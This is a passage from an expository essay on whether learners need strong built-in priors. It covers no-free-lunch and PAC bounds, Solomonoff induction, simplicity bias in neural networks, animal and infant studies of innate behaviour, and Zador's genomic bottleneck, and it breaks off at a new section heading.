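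The number of examples needed can become unmanageable, though. In the lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*, Gomes applies the bound to a learner that considers every possible policy on $n$ binary features. There are $2^{2^n}$ of these policies, so the number of examples needed grows as $2^n$. For 20 features the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different messages. This learner doesn't favour any policy over another, and by the time it is reliable, there are hardly any new messages left for it to generalise to.

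The smaller class helps only if it contains the right policy or something close to it. Suppose the right policy is again to reject mail with exactly one of "click" and red text, and that all four combinations of those two features are equally common. Then the best possible list contains both features, and it gets a quarter of the mail wrong however many messages the user labels. The bound is still true, but it applies only to hypotheses that fit all the data, and with enough data no list will. A second bound in the textbook chapter is for learners who can't assume that any hypothesis in the class is right. For $2^{20}$ hypotheses it requires about 3,500 examples, and it guarantees only that each hypothesis's error rate on the examples is within 0.05 of its true error rate, so a wrong assumption would at least show up as a high error rate.

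These bounds are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, even though they make no assumption about which worlds are likely. Wolpert argues that they hold the true rule fixed and average over the samples one might have drawn, whereas a real learner has one sample and doesn't know the rule. Many such results also count cases the learner has already seen when measuring error. If all labellings are equally likely, a small class will rarely contain a hypothesis that fits a large sample, so the guarantee will usually have nothing to apply to.

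### Are all worlds equally likely?

The obvious objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it gives equal weight to every labelling, however chaotic. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years. If all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Treating all labellings as equally likely means assuming that the past contains no information about the future, so it isn't surprising that no algorithm does well.

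Wolpert says that he uses the uniform average as a tool, not as a description of the real world, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. But he insists that knowing the world isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm to use, since it could be non-uniform in a way that favours a rival. In his 1996 paper he also put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a learning algorithm, because the algorithms come out equal again if one averages over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the uniform assumption from problems to distributions of problems. They think it was Wolpert's job to justify that assumption, and that he has given no good reason for it at either level.

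Wolpert seems right that logic alone can't prove the world favours one learning method over another, much as David Hume argued about induction in the eighteenth century. But his critics also seem right that this is no reason to think the methods work equally well in practice. Animals and machines both live in a world with many regularities, so the question about brains and machines doesn't depend on solving Hume's problem. It depends on how specific a learner's assumptions must be for it to benefit from those regularities.

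### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general assumption in 1964. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s, and consider every computer program that could produce such a string. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, which discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest.

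After seeing a million 1s, a learner like this expects another 1. A program that prints 1s forever is very short, while one that prints exactly a million 1s and then a 0 has to specify where to stop, so it is longer and has less weight. The learner also continues Zador's sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because "count up in twos" is shorter to write than the formula that leads to 42. Yet the prior contains nothing about even numbers, spam or the colour of the sky. It also doesn't rule out any pattern that a program could produce, so with enough data the learner can come to believe in a very complicated one.

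The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Among strings of $n$ bits, the fraction with a program at least $k$ bits shorter is at most $2^{1-k}$, so at most about one in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits. A uniform average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to find.

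Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Its weights also depend on the programming language. The choice of language can change $K$ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters to a learner with unlimited data, but it could matter a good deal to one with only a few examples. Wolpert replies that work of this kind doesn't refute his no-free-lunch theorem, because it simply assumes a particular prior, which is "completely consistent" with the theorem. He is right, and the theorem requires little, since a preference for short programs is enough to count as a prior.

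### Do neural networks prefer simple patterns?

Solomonoff's ideal can't be computed, so its practical use depends largely on whether real networks have a similar preference. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do, and that real data suit it. They used an ordinary compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the collection's contents at random, the program could only reduce it to 837 megabytes. The difference was smaller for a collection of recorded speech, which compressed to 8.4 gigabytes intact and 9.7 shuffled. So the data have patterns that even a crude general-purpose program can exploit, which would practically never happen if all datasets were equally likely.

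They then tested convolutional networks, which engineers designed for photographs, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row of a table into a small image in which every pixel was one entry. Convolutional networks treat neighbouring pixels as related, and although neighbouring pixels in these images had no such relationship, the networks still classified new rows well. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on each network's error from how far they could compress the trained network, and this limit was close to the error they measured. They conclude that a preference for simple solutions accounts for almost all of the networks' success. At any rate, the networks' assumptions about photographs can't explain it.

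They also tested language models on number sequences. They generated the sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and its larger versions had a stronger preference for simple ones. But GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may have learned this preference from it.

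To isolate the effect of training, Goldblum and colleagues had untrained and trained versions of the older GPT-2 generate strings of 100 binary symbols. They measured each string's complexity by the number of symbols before it starts repeating.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 (large), untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 (base), trained | 60.81 |
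| GPT-2 (large), trained | 46.34 |

The paper stresses that even untrained networks are biased toward simplicity, and with 100,000 strings from each source, the difference is certainly not due to chance. But a difference of 0.36 out of 98 is tiny, and nearly all of the bias GPT-2 showed in this test came from training on text. An untrained network's output is also only indirect evidence of which solutions it will reach when it learns. The result still counts against the claim that these networks start out with a strong simplicity prior and need nothing else.

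Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove all real datasets are simple, and that a pattern with a short description may still be hard for a network. Transformers do a fixed amount of computation for each piece of input, so they can't carry out many short programs that would generalise well. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed at simple problems with a recursive structure. So what is simple for a network only partly overlaps with what is simple by Solomonoff's definition.

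### Preferences instead of restrictions

Zador's claim that every learner needs restrictions reflects a traditional view of how to prevent overfitting, which is when a learner fits its training data perfectly but fails on new cases. In 2019 he argued that large networks need so much labelled data because a network with more adjustable parameters generally needs more data to set them. On this view, a learner that could represent almost anything would need almost unlimited data unless it had built-in limits.

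Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that limits are unnecessary and that a preference is enough. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. (He is also one of Goldblum's co-authors, so the two papers aren't independent of each other.) His main example is a polynomial, $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_Jx^J$, which the learner fits to data by minimising

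$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The second term is a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner will use $w_0$ and $w_1$ and leave the other weights near zero, even if $J$ is 150. If the data wiggle, the learner will use higher terms when they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial with 15th-order polynomials with and without this kind of penalty, on three problems of differing complexity and with training sets of many sizes. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two throughout.

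There is a version of the earlier bound for this situation. If $P(h)$ is the prior weight of the hypothesis $h$ that the learner ends up with, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{true error of } h \;\le\; \text{training error of } h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The size of the class no longer appears in the bound. The class can contain infinitely many hypotheses, including absurd ones, because the bound depends instead on how much weight the prior gave to the one selected. With a simplicity prior, that weight depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. Wilson cites such a calculation for a network with millions of parameters that sorted small photographs into ten categories. It guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. A bound based on the number of parameters instead of the prior would not have given a useful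 guarantee.

This also helps to explain a 2016 experiment that puzzled many researchers. Image networks learned completely random labels for their training pictures, yet networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were correct. Since the networks can fit random labels, their ability to generalise can't come from a limit on what they can represent. Wilson's polynomial can likewise fit pure noise, but it takes a simpler form when the data allow it.

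It is less clear where a neural network's preference for simple solutions comes from, because nobody writes in a penalty like the polynomial's. Wilson reports that larger networks often take up less memory after compression than smaller ones trained on the same problem, and he calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that simple solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones. If that holds more widely, much of the prior is in the network's design and rather little of it is in gradient descent.

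### How much does a learner have to assume?

Premise 1 is true, but it is much weaker than the argument from evolution needs. A learner must favour some explanations over others in advance, whether that preference comes from natural selection, an engineer or earlier learning. The theorems also don't require the learner to start with detailed knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues mention a vision network, close to the best of its time, whose design fits in 280 characters of code. A useful prior need not be specific to a domain either, since one network design can work on both photographs and tables of airline delays.

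The theory still allows a weaker claim for evolution, that evolved knowledge lets an animal learn from less data. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan point out that two people can describe hypotheses in different languages, and each can justifiably trust a hypothesis that fits the data and is short in their own language. There are fewer than $2^b$ hypotheses that take fewer than $b$ bits to write down, so few of them will fit the data by luck. Suppose natural selection gave brains a language in which "solid object" or "someone who wants something" is a single word. A fact about the world that takes 100 bits in a general-purpose language might then take only 20, and by the earlier bound an animal could learn it from about 340 examples where another learner needs 1,450. On these numbers, the other learner can still learn the fact, although the difference in data could be far larger for facts that take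 very long descriptions in the general-purpose language.

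## What are animals and people born with?

According to premise 2 of the argument from evolution, natural selection gave biological minds strong priors that fit the world well. In theory, such priors could let an animal learn from much less data, but only experiments can show whether animals have them. The obvious way to test whether a trait is innate is to withhold the experience the animal could have learned it from and see whether the trait still appears.

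### Mice that dig the right burrow

Researchers can withhold experience by controlling what a young animal sees and hears, or by cross-fostering (giving newborns to parents of another species). They can also test animals soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn. But cross-fostering doesn't change an animal's time in the womb, and long deprivation may damage an ability the animal was born with. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that nobody can deprive human babies of early experience, so even a two-day-old may have learned something.

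Some differences in behavior between animal populations are not inborn. Deer mice on islands differ in aggression from those on the mainland, but Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, note that the difference disappears when the offspring of wild mice grow up in the same laboratory.

Research on burrowing found the opposite. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. Its sister species, the deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs one short tunnel to a nest. Hoekstra and Robinson report that mice of both species dig their own species' burrow even if they have never seen one or touched soil. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017), Metz, Bedford and colleagues swapped pups between the two species. From 21 days of age, 12 of 14 fostered oldfield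 mice dug complete burrows. Fostered oldfield pups dug escape tunnels in 8 of 16 tests, and those that stayed with their own parents did so in 22 of 53. Fostered deer mice never dug an escape tunnel. The samples are small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of parenting.

Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, bred one stretch of chromosome from oldfield mice, less than 0.5% of the genome, into deer mice and compared siblings that shared parents and a cage. Siblings with one copy of the oldfield version dug burrows of 13.6 cm on average, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The researchers then filmed mice digging into a sand-filled tube. Both species used the same digging movements, but oldfield mice spent more time digging, and about 30% of their movements were powerful kicks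 with the hind legs, compared with about 3% for deer mice. The stretch of chromosome increased the share of kicks but had no detectable effect on how long the mice dug.

So at least part of the difference in burrow length comes from how much a mouse wants to dig and which movements it chooses, and that part doesn't require a mental plan of the finished tunnel. But more digging and kicking don't explain why only one of the species adds an escape tunnel.

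### Four things evolution might supply

The burrowing experiments show that "innate" can refer to quite different things. Evolution might supply:

- ready behaviours, which an animal can perform competently without practice, such as digging a burrow;
- representations, which pick out something in the world, such as a face detector or a concept of a solid object;
- brain architecture and its learning rule, meaning how regions connect and how those connections change with experience;
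- drives or rewards, which determine what an animal seeks, avoids or attends to.

Representations and learning rules are priors directly, but drives are priors only indirectly, because they change which data the animal collects. The claim that babies know about objects is about an innate representation, while Sutskever's suspicion that people have better machine learning is about the learning rule. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to the other.

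### What newly hatched chicks approach

Chicks can walk and see within hours of hatching, so researchers can keep them in the dark until the test. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each one a six-minute choice between two screens at opposite ends of a runway, each showing only 13 moving dots. The dots followed the joints of a walking hen in one film, and in others they kept the shape of a rigid, rotating hen or moved at random. Chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the rigid hen or the random dots. But they were equally drawn to a walking cat, a potential predator, and to a scrambled hen, in which each dot kept its motion but was shifted to a different position.

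The preference therefore seems to be for the way vertebrates move in general. As a vertebrate moves, two dots on the same leg stay the same distance apart while their distance from the body changes. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that the preference helps with imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. A chick that approaches animal-like movement will usually find its mother and can then learn what she looks like, so it doesn't need to inherit a description of her. Before the test, each chick walked on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had found that these preferences need such activity to develop. This gave the chicks experience, but not of moving animals, so the preference is still innate in the sense used here.

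Chicks also prefer faces. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) showed human newborns and chicks the same human face beside a patch of visual noise with matching colours and spatial frequencies (roughly, the same mix of coarse and fine detail). Both turned towards the face more, although the chicks had never seen one. In earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, chicks approached a stuffed hen's head or a stuffed polecat as readily as a whole hen, but they preferred a whole hen to a box covered with pieces of hen's pelt.

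Testing which stimulus an animal approaches can't easily separate what the animal represents from what it is motivated to approach. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) found that inexperienced female chicks prefer two hens, shown as moving dots, that face each other to two that face apart, while males have no preference. They attribute the males' lack of preference to low social motivation. If they are right, males may see the difference but not care about it.

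Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, describe recordings from neurons in the forebrain of chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons responded strongly to a simple pattern of features arranged like a face, and much less when the pattern was upside down or asymmetrical. This is good evidence that chicks have an innate, though very coarse, representation of faces.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

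Whether primates inherit anything similar is much more controversial. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) reared infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any face. He reported that they preferred faces in photographs and could tell faces apart. The monkeys then saw either only human faces or only monkey faces for a month, and afterwards could distinguish faces of that species but had great difficulty with the other. Zador cites such a preference as a sign of innate mechanisms, with individual faces learned from experience.

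Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They hand-reared three macaques while wearing welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. The monkeys had toys and plenty of handling, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Normally reared macaques develop face patches, areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The three face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, but they did develop areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. When the monkeys freely viewed 19 pictures containing both faces and hands, all four normally reared monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

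Arcaro and colleagues argue that monkeys don't inherit a template for faces. In their account, the visual cortex has a map of the visual field at birth, and monkeys learn to look straight at whatever matters to them, which for most monkeys means faces. Faces therefore keep stimulating the part of the map that handles central vision, and this part comes to specialise in them. Arcaro and colleagues also looked again at Sugita's results and noted that neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. A non-significant result from a few animals doesn't show that there was no preference, but it makes Sugita's study much weaker evidence than it first appears.

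Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that an innate detector could be below the cortex, or that the long deprivation could have made development abnormal. Arcaro and colleagues had already argued that a predisposition that disappears without exposure to faces would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But they showed their monkeys no pictures of faces until the age of 90 days, so the monkeys could have had a bias earlier. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old macaques with no experience of faces that supports an early, coarse representation of faces.

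An inborn face detector might be located in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* reports that this structure detects faces in under 50 milliseconds. But the experiment used adult macaques, and the response depended on signals that had passed through early visual cortex, so it isn't clear that a newborn's midbrain could do this. Monkeys seem to need to see faces to develop face patches. If they inherit anything specific to faces, it is probably a rough detector that directs their gaze.

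### Core knowledge in human infants

The best-known proposal for richer innate representations is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis. She proposes that infants start with separate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. (By 2022 she counted six, having split space into places and shapes and added a system for social beings.) The object system treats things as connected wholes that move along continuous paths, don't pass through one another, and affect one another only on contact. The agent system treats actions as directed at goals. The number system is approximate, so six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. The space system represents the shape of the surroundings, which toddlers use to get their bearings in a room.

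Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. A researcher repeats an event until the infant gets bored, then shows new events and times how long the infant looks at each one. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung all the way through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with that motion. The researchers concluded that the infants knew that the hidden box still existed and that the screen couldn't pass through it.

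Critics reply that looking time measures interest, which can have many causes. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported that infants looked longer at the full swing even with no box in the way, perhaps because they like to see more movement. Baillargeon's control experiments without a box had found no such preference. It is also hard to predict whether infants will prefer something new or familiar, so researchers have a lot of freedom to interpret the results afterward.

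Large replications have had mixed results. In 2020 ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories, tested whether babies listen longer to speech addressed to infants than to speech addressed to adults, often by timing how long they looked at a screen. They did, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations across 67 laboratories, about half the effect earlier studies had suggested. A second project retested a 2007 finding that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. In the original study, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper, but in the replication 49% of 567 infants from 37 laboratories did, about the rate expected by chance.

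Neither project tested Spelke's object system, and the second measured reaching, so they don't refute core knowledge. But they are a good reason not to put much weight on small infant studies that nobody has repeated on this scale. Even a reliable result at five months could reflect what babies had learned by then, so newborns offer a stricter test. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues found that babies about two days old looked longer at pictures whose number of objects matched the number of syllables they were hearing, at least when the matching and non-matching numbers differed by a factor of three. That is hard to explain by learning, but it supports only a rough sense of number.

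### Can one part of the cortex do another's job?

Experiments on ferrets suggest that the cortex does not come with detailed representations already wired in, because a region that normally processes sound can develop to process vision. In a study published in 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as in normal visual cortex, although their layout was less orderly. In a companion study, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to go to different places for a light and for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, they mostly responded to it as a light.

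The informal essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats the ferrets as evidence that the whole cortex uses one general learning method. It also cites blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process using parts of their "visual" cortex. Other researchers have found that this cortex responds to language in people blind from birth, and that disrupting it with magnetic pulses interferes with reading Braille and finding suitable verbs. This role in language is particularly hard to explain if evolution fixed each region's function in detail, because language is so different from vision.

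This flexibility has limits. The essay admits that the same cortical areas appear in nearly the same places in every individual, which seems to favour innate specialisation. Arcaro and colleagues can explain the position of monkeys' face patches by where the monkeys look, but this can't easily account for findings in people who have never seen. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces by touch in a brain scanner. A region of the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people's face area lies, responded selectively to the faces. The participants had presumably touched faces before, so the representation itself need not be innate, but the result suggests that something other than vision helps determine where it forms, perhaps the region's inherited connections to the rest of the brain.

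The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that famous cases of this kind, including the ferrets and blind people, mostly show the brain strengthening abilities that a region already had. Auditory and visual cortex may share enough basic circuitry that either can detect patterns in the other's input. If so, evolution supplied an architecture that works for several senses, and how much of it is specialised remains an open question.

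### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts this flexibility but also gives evolution a large role. In a series of essays from 2022, he argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch". He means that these parts at first produce signals that are useless to the animal and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. Evolution still supplied their learning rules, their large-scale wiring and the settings that control when and how fast each part learns, so they are not blank slates.

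The remaining parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain most of what evolution specified about the animal's interests. They produce hunger, pain and many reflexes, and they send reward and other training signals to the parts that learn. They also have crude detectors of their own. For example, a brainstem circuit that responds to face-like shapes could make a baby look at faces and find them rewarding, and the cortex would then learn what faces are. On this view, people learn the concept of a face, but innate circuits lead nearly everyone to learn it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* similarly argues that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

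This fits the chicks' attraction to moving dots and the masked-carer experiment quite well. The face-selective neurons in inexperienced chicks are harder to explain, because they are in a part of the forebrain that Byrnes would expect to learn from scratch. Brain recordings also suggest that the cortex contributes to babies' responses to faces at one to four days old. Kobylkov and Vallortigara acknowledge that these signals might start below the cortex and only pass through it, in which case Byrnes could be right. One could test this by blocking the lower areas in a chick that has never seen a face and checking whether the forebrain neurons still respond to one.

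Byrnes's 96% is also limited evidence of how important the innate part is, because a small set of rewards can have a large effect on what a big learning system learns. Similarly, a few lines of code determine what Graham's spam filter counts.

### An innate map with learned places

Zador thinks most of what animals do is innate, but one of his examples involves both inheritance and learning. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot, and together they form a map of the surroundings. Rat pups have such a map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so Zador concludes that the tendency to form maps is innate. What each map contains is learned, since the cells take on new locations whenever the animal enters a new environment.

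Zebra finches similarly inherit a readiness to learn song at a certain age, but they learn the tune from a tutor. *Fantastic beasts and how to study them* notes that a young finch will fail to learn its parent's song if it doesn't hear a tutor between about 25 and 65 days after hatching.

Exactly what the rat inherits is less certain. Pups crawl around the nest for some time before they first leave it at about two and a half weeks, and their place cells become more stable over the following weeks. Evolution may have wired the map directly, or it may have supplied a learning rule that produces a map in any animal that moves about. The second possibility is compatible with Byrnes's view. Either would be a prior that fits the world, because places stay where they are and nearby places connect to one another.

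Premise 2 is therefore true in at least some cases, but the best-documented priors differ greatly in how useful they would be to a general learner. The oldfield mouse's digging is detailed but helps with little besides burrows. The rat's tendency to form maps contains no information about any particular place, so it works in places none of the rat's ancestors visited. The rich representations Spelke proposes would fall somewhere in between. How many of them evolution could have supplied depends partly on how much a genome can specify.

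## How much could the genome pass on?

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each base pair can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the genome can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Nearly everything that evolution passes on to a newborn's brain has to fit into this space, along with the instructions for building the other organs and keeping cells alive.

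### Why a list of connections doesn't fit

The human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, and each has at least 1,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 36.5$ bits, so a complete list of where every synapse leads would need

$$10^{14} \times 36.5 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The order of entries in each neuron's list doesn't matter, so a shorter code could use about 28 bits per synapse, but the full list would still be about 450,000 times too long for the genome, and it would leave out how strong each connection is. Zador, who made essentially this calculation in 2019, calls the limit the "genomic bottleneck".

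The genome of the nematode worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one neuron takes just over 8 bits, so the full list would need about 58,000 bits, and the genome can hold around 200 million. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

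A mammal's genome therefore has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size, and adding "but only to neighbours of the other type" gives a more complicated pattern. Neurons have surface proteins that help growing fibres find the right targets. Repeating a circuit also saves space, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of one small circuit.

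### Why Zador expects animals to inherit so much

Zador thinks selection generally favours innate behaviour despite the bottleneck. He imagines species X, which performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and species Y, which starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two are otherwise alike, X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner. Many animals have very little time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

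But the two species may differ in other ways. Learning can make an animal more capable than inheritance alone would, especially if its surroundings change within its lifetime. The species with the worse start can then still win. So Zador expects selection to find a balance between innate and learned behaviour. He calls humans an outlier because we spend so long immature and learning. This exception is awkward for his argument, because humans are the species whose general intelligence most needs explaining.

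Zador then suggests that the bottleneck may help by acting as a regulariser, which is anything that discourages a learner from adopting complicated solutions, like the penalty on high powers of $x$ in Wilson's polynomial. A genome has no room to record every detail of what worked for earlier generations, so selection may favour wiring rules that are useful in many situations. His example is the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex. He contrasts this with transfer learning, in which engineers start a network on a new task with weights learned on an old one. They usually copy all or most of the weights, so the network also keeps whatever was specific to the old task.

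The bottleneck may be useful, or it may just be a limit that evolution couldn't avoid. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been much bigger. This is weak evidence that the limit was avoidable, because much of the DNA in very large genomes consists of repeated sequences, and the lungfish may not inherit more usable information than we do. Selection also has to keep harmful mutations out of the DNA that matters, which gets harder as the amount of that DNA grows. That could keep the useful part of a genome small even if its small size did nothing to help brains generalise.

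### Growing a network from a small "genome"

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested these ideas on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They paired a large network that does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, with small networks that act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the proteins that mark real neurons. A genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair sets all the large network's connections.

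The researchers trained the large network on its task for a short time. They then trained the genome networks to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the genome networks' output as the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this 500 times. The genome networks are far too small to memorise all the weights, so they can only succeed by finding patterns in them.

The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the genome networks that generated it had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. The digit network recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 10% for random guessing.

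| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the weights of the generated digit network, its accuracy before training fell to chance. The genome networks had therefore captured where each weight belongs as well as how large the weights tend to be.

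The evidence that the bottleneck works as a regulariser is more mixed. A digit network grown from its genome learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. The standard method of copying all the weights cut training from about twenty passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were specific to the original photographs.

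In another experiment, a network controlled a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forward. Cheetahs whose networks started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or glide on their backs. Those whose networks were grown from a genome moved conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. This is the paper's best evidence for a regularising effect, but the compression was only 4.9-fold.

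The experiments show that compact rules can produce quite specific skills, though a 1,000-fold compression is still far from the 600,000-fold gap in the human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could be compressed much more if their weights contain enough pattern. An important difference from biological evolution, which they acknowledge, is that what the large network learns goes back into its genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and natural selection doesn't normally work this way.

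### Was evolution our pretraining?

Zador suggests that engineers who train a network from scratch are repeating the work of evolution as well as the learning done within a lifetime. People often make a similar point to explain why language models need so much more data than children do, saying that humans had their pretraining over millions of years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the results of such pretraining, since it is 3 gigabytes and the largest models take up terabytes. His figure seems to allow a whole byte for each base pair. At 2 bits each, the genome is a quarter of that size, which strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough guess for current ones, would be over 6,000 times as large as this smaller figure if each parameter took a byte.

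Patel concludes that evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings such as how many layers a network has or how quickly it learns, and a loss function is the formula whose value training is meant to minimise. On this view, the equivalent of training the weights happens within each person's lifetime.

The genome is too small to pass on an arbitrary set of trained weights to a newborn. But trained weights are not arbitrary, and a much shorter description can sometimes generate them. One of the networks that Shuvaev and colleagues compressed played a video game almost as well as the original before any further training, even when compressed about 3,500-fold. Nobody has shown anything like this for a language model, which has to store many unrelated facts.

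A short prior can also be a strong one. A genome of $b$ bits can specify at most $2^b$ different starting points for a brain, but this doesn't limit how much data any one of them will save. For example, a network layer that turns a picture of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of the same size has $784^2 = 614{,}656$ weights to learn if every input can affect every output, but only 9 if it applies the same 3-by-3 filter everywhere. This short rule removes more than 99.99% of the weights, and it works well because an object looks much the same wherever it is in a picture. Convolutional networks use this rule, and Zador gives them as an example of the kind of constraint that evolution might supply.

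Short instructions can also require a huge amount of computation to carry out. Zador mentions the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which fits in a few lines even with the rules of Go included. If the genome's instructions for the brain are like this, they could strongly influence what a person ends up knowing while still depending on years of learning, much as Patel supposes.

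A small genome can't pass on a large collection of unrelated facts. But if just 1% of the genome's capacity specified the brain's wiring, that would still be nearly 8 megabytes, enough for the text of about fifteen novels. "Solid objects don't pass through one another" would need very little of that, so the size of the genome isn't a good argument against Spelke's proposal that infants start with core knowledge of objects. It is harder to explain how rules about which cells connect to which could express an idea like "solid object", particularly if the cortex forms its representations by learning.

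### The case for inherited rewards

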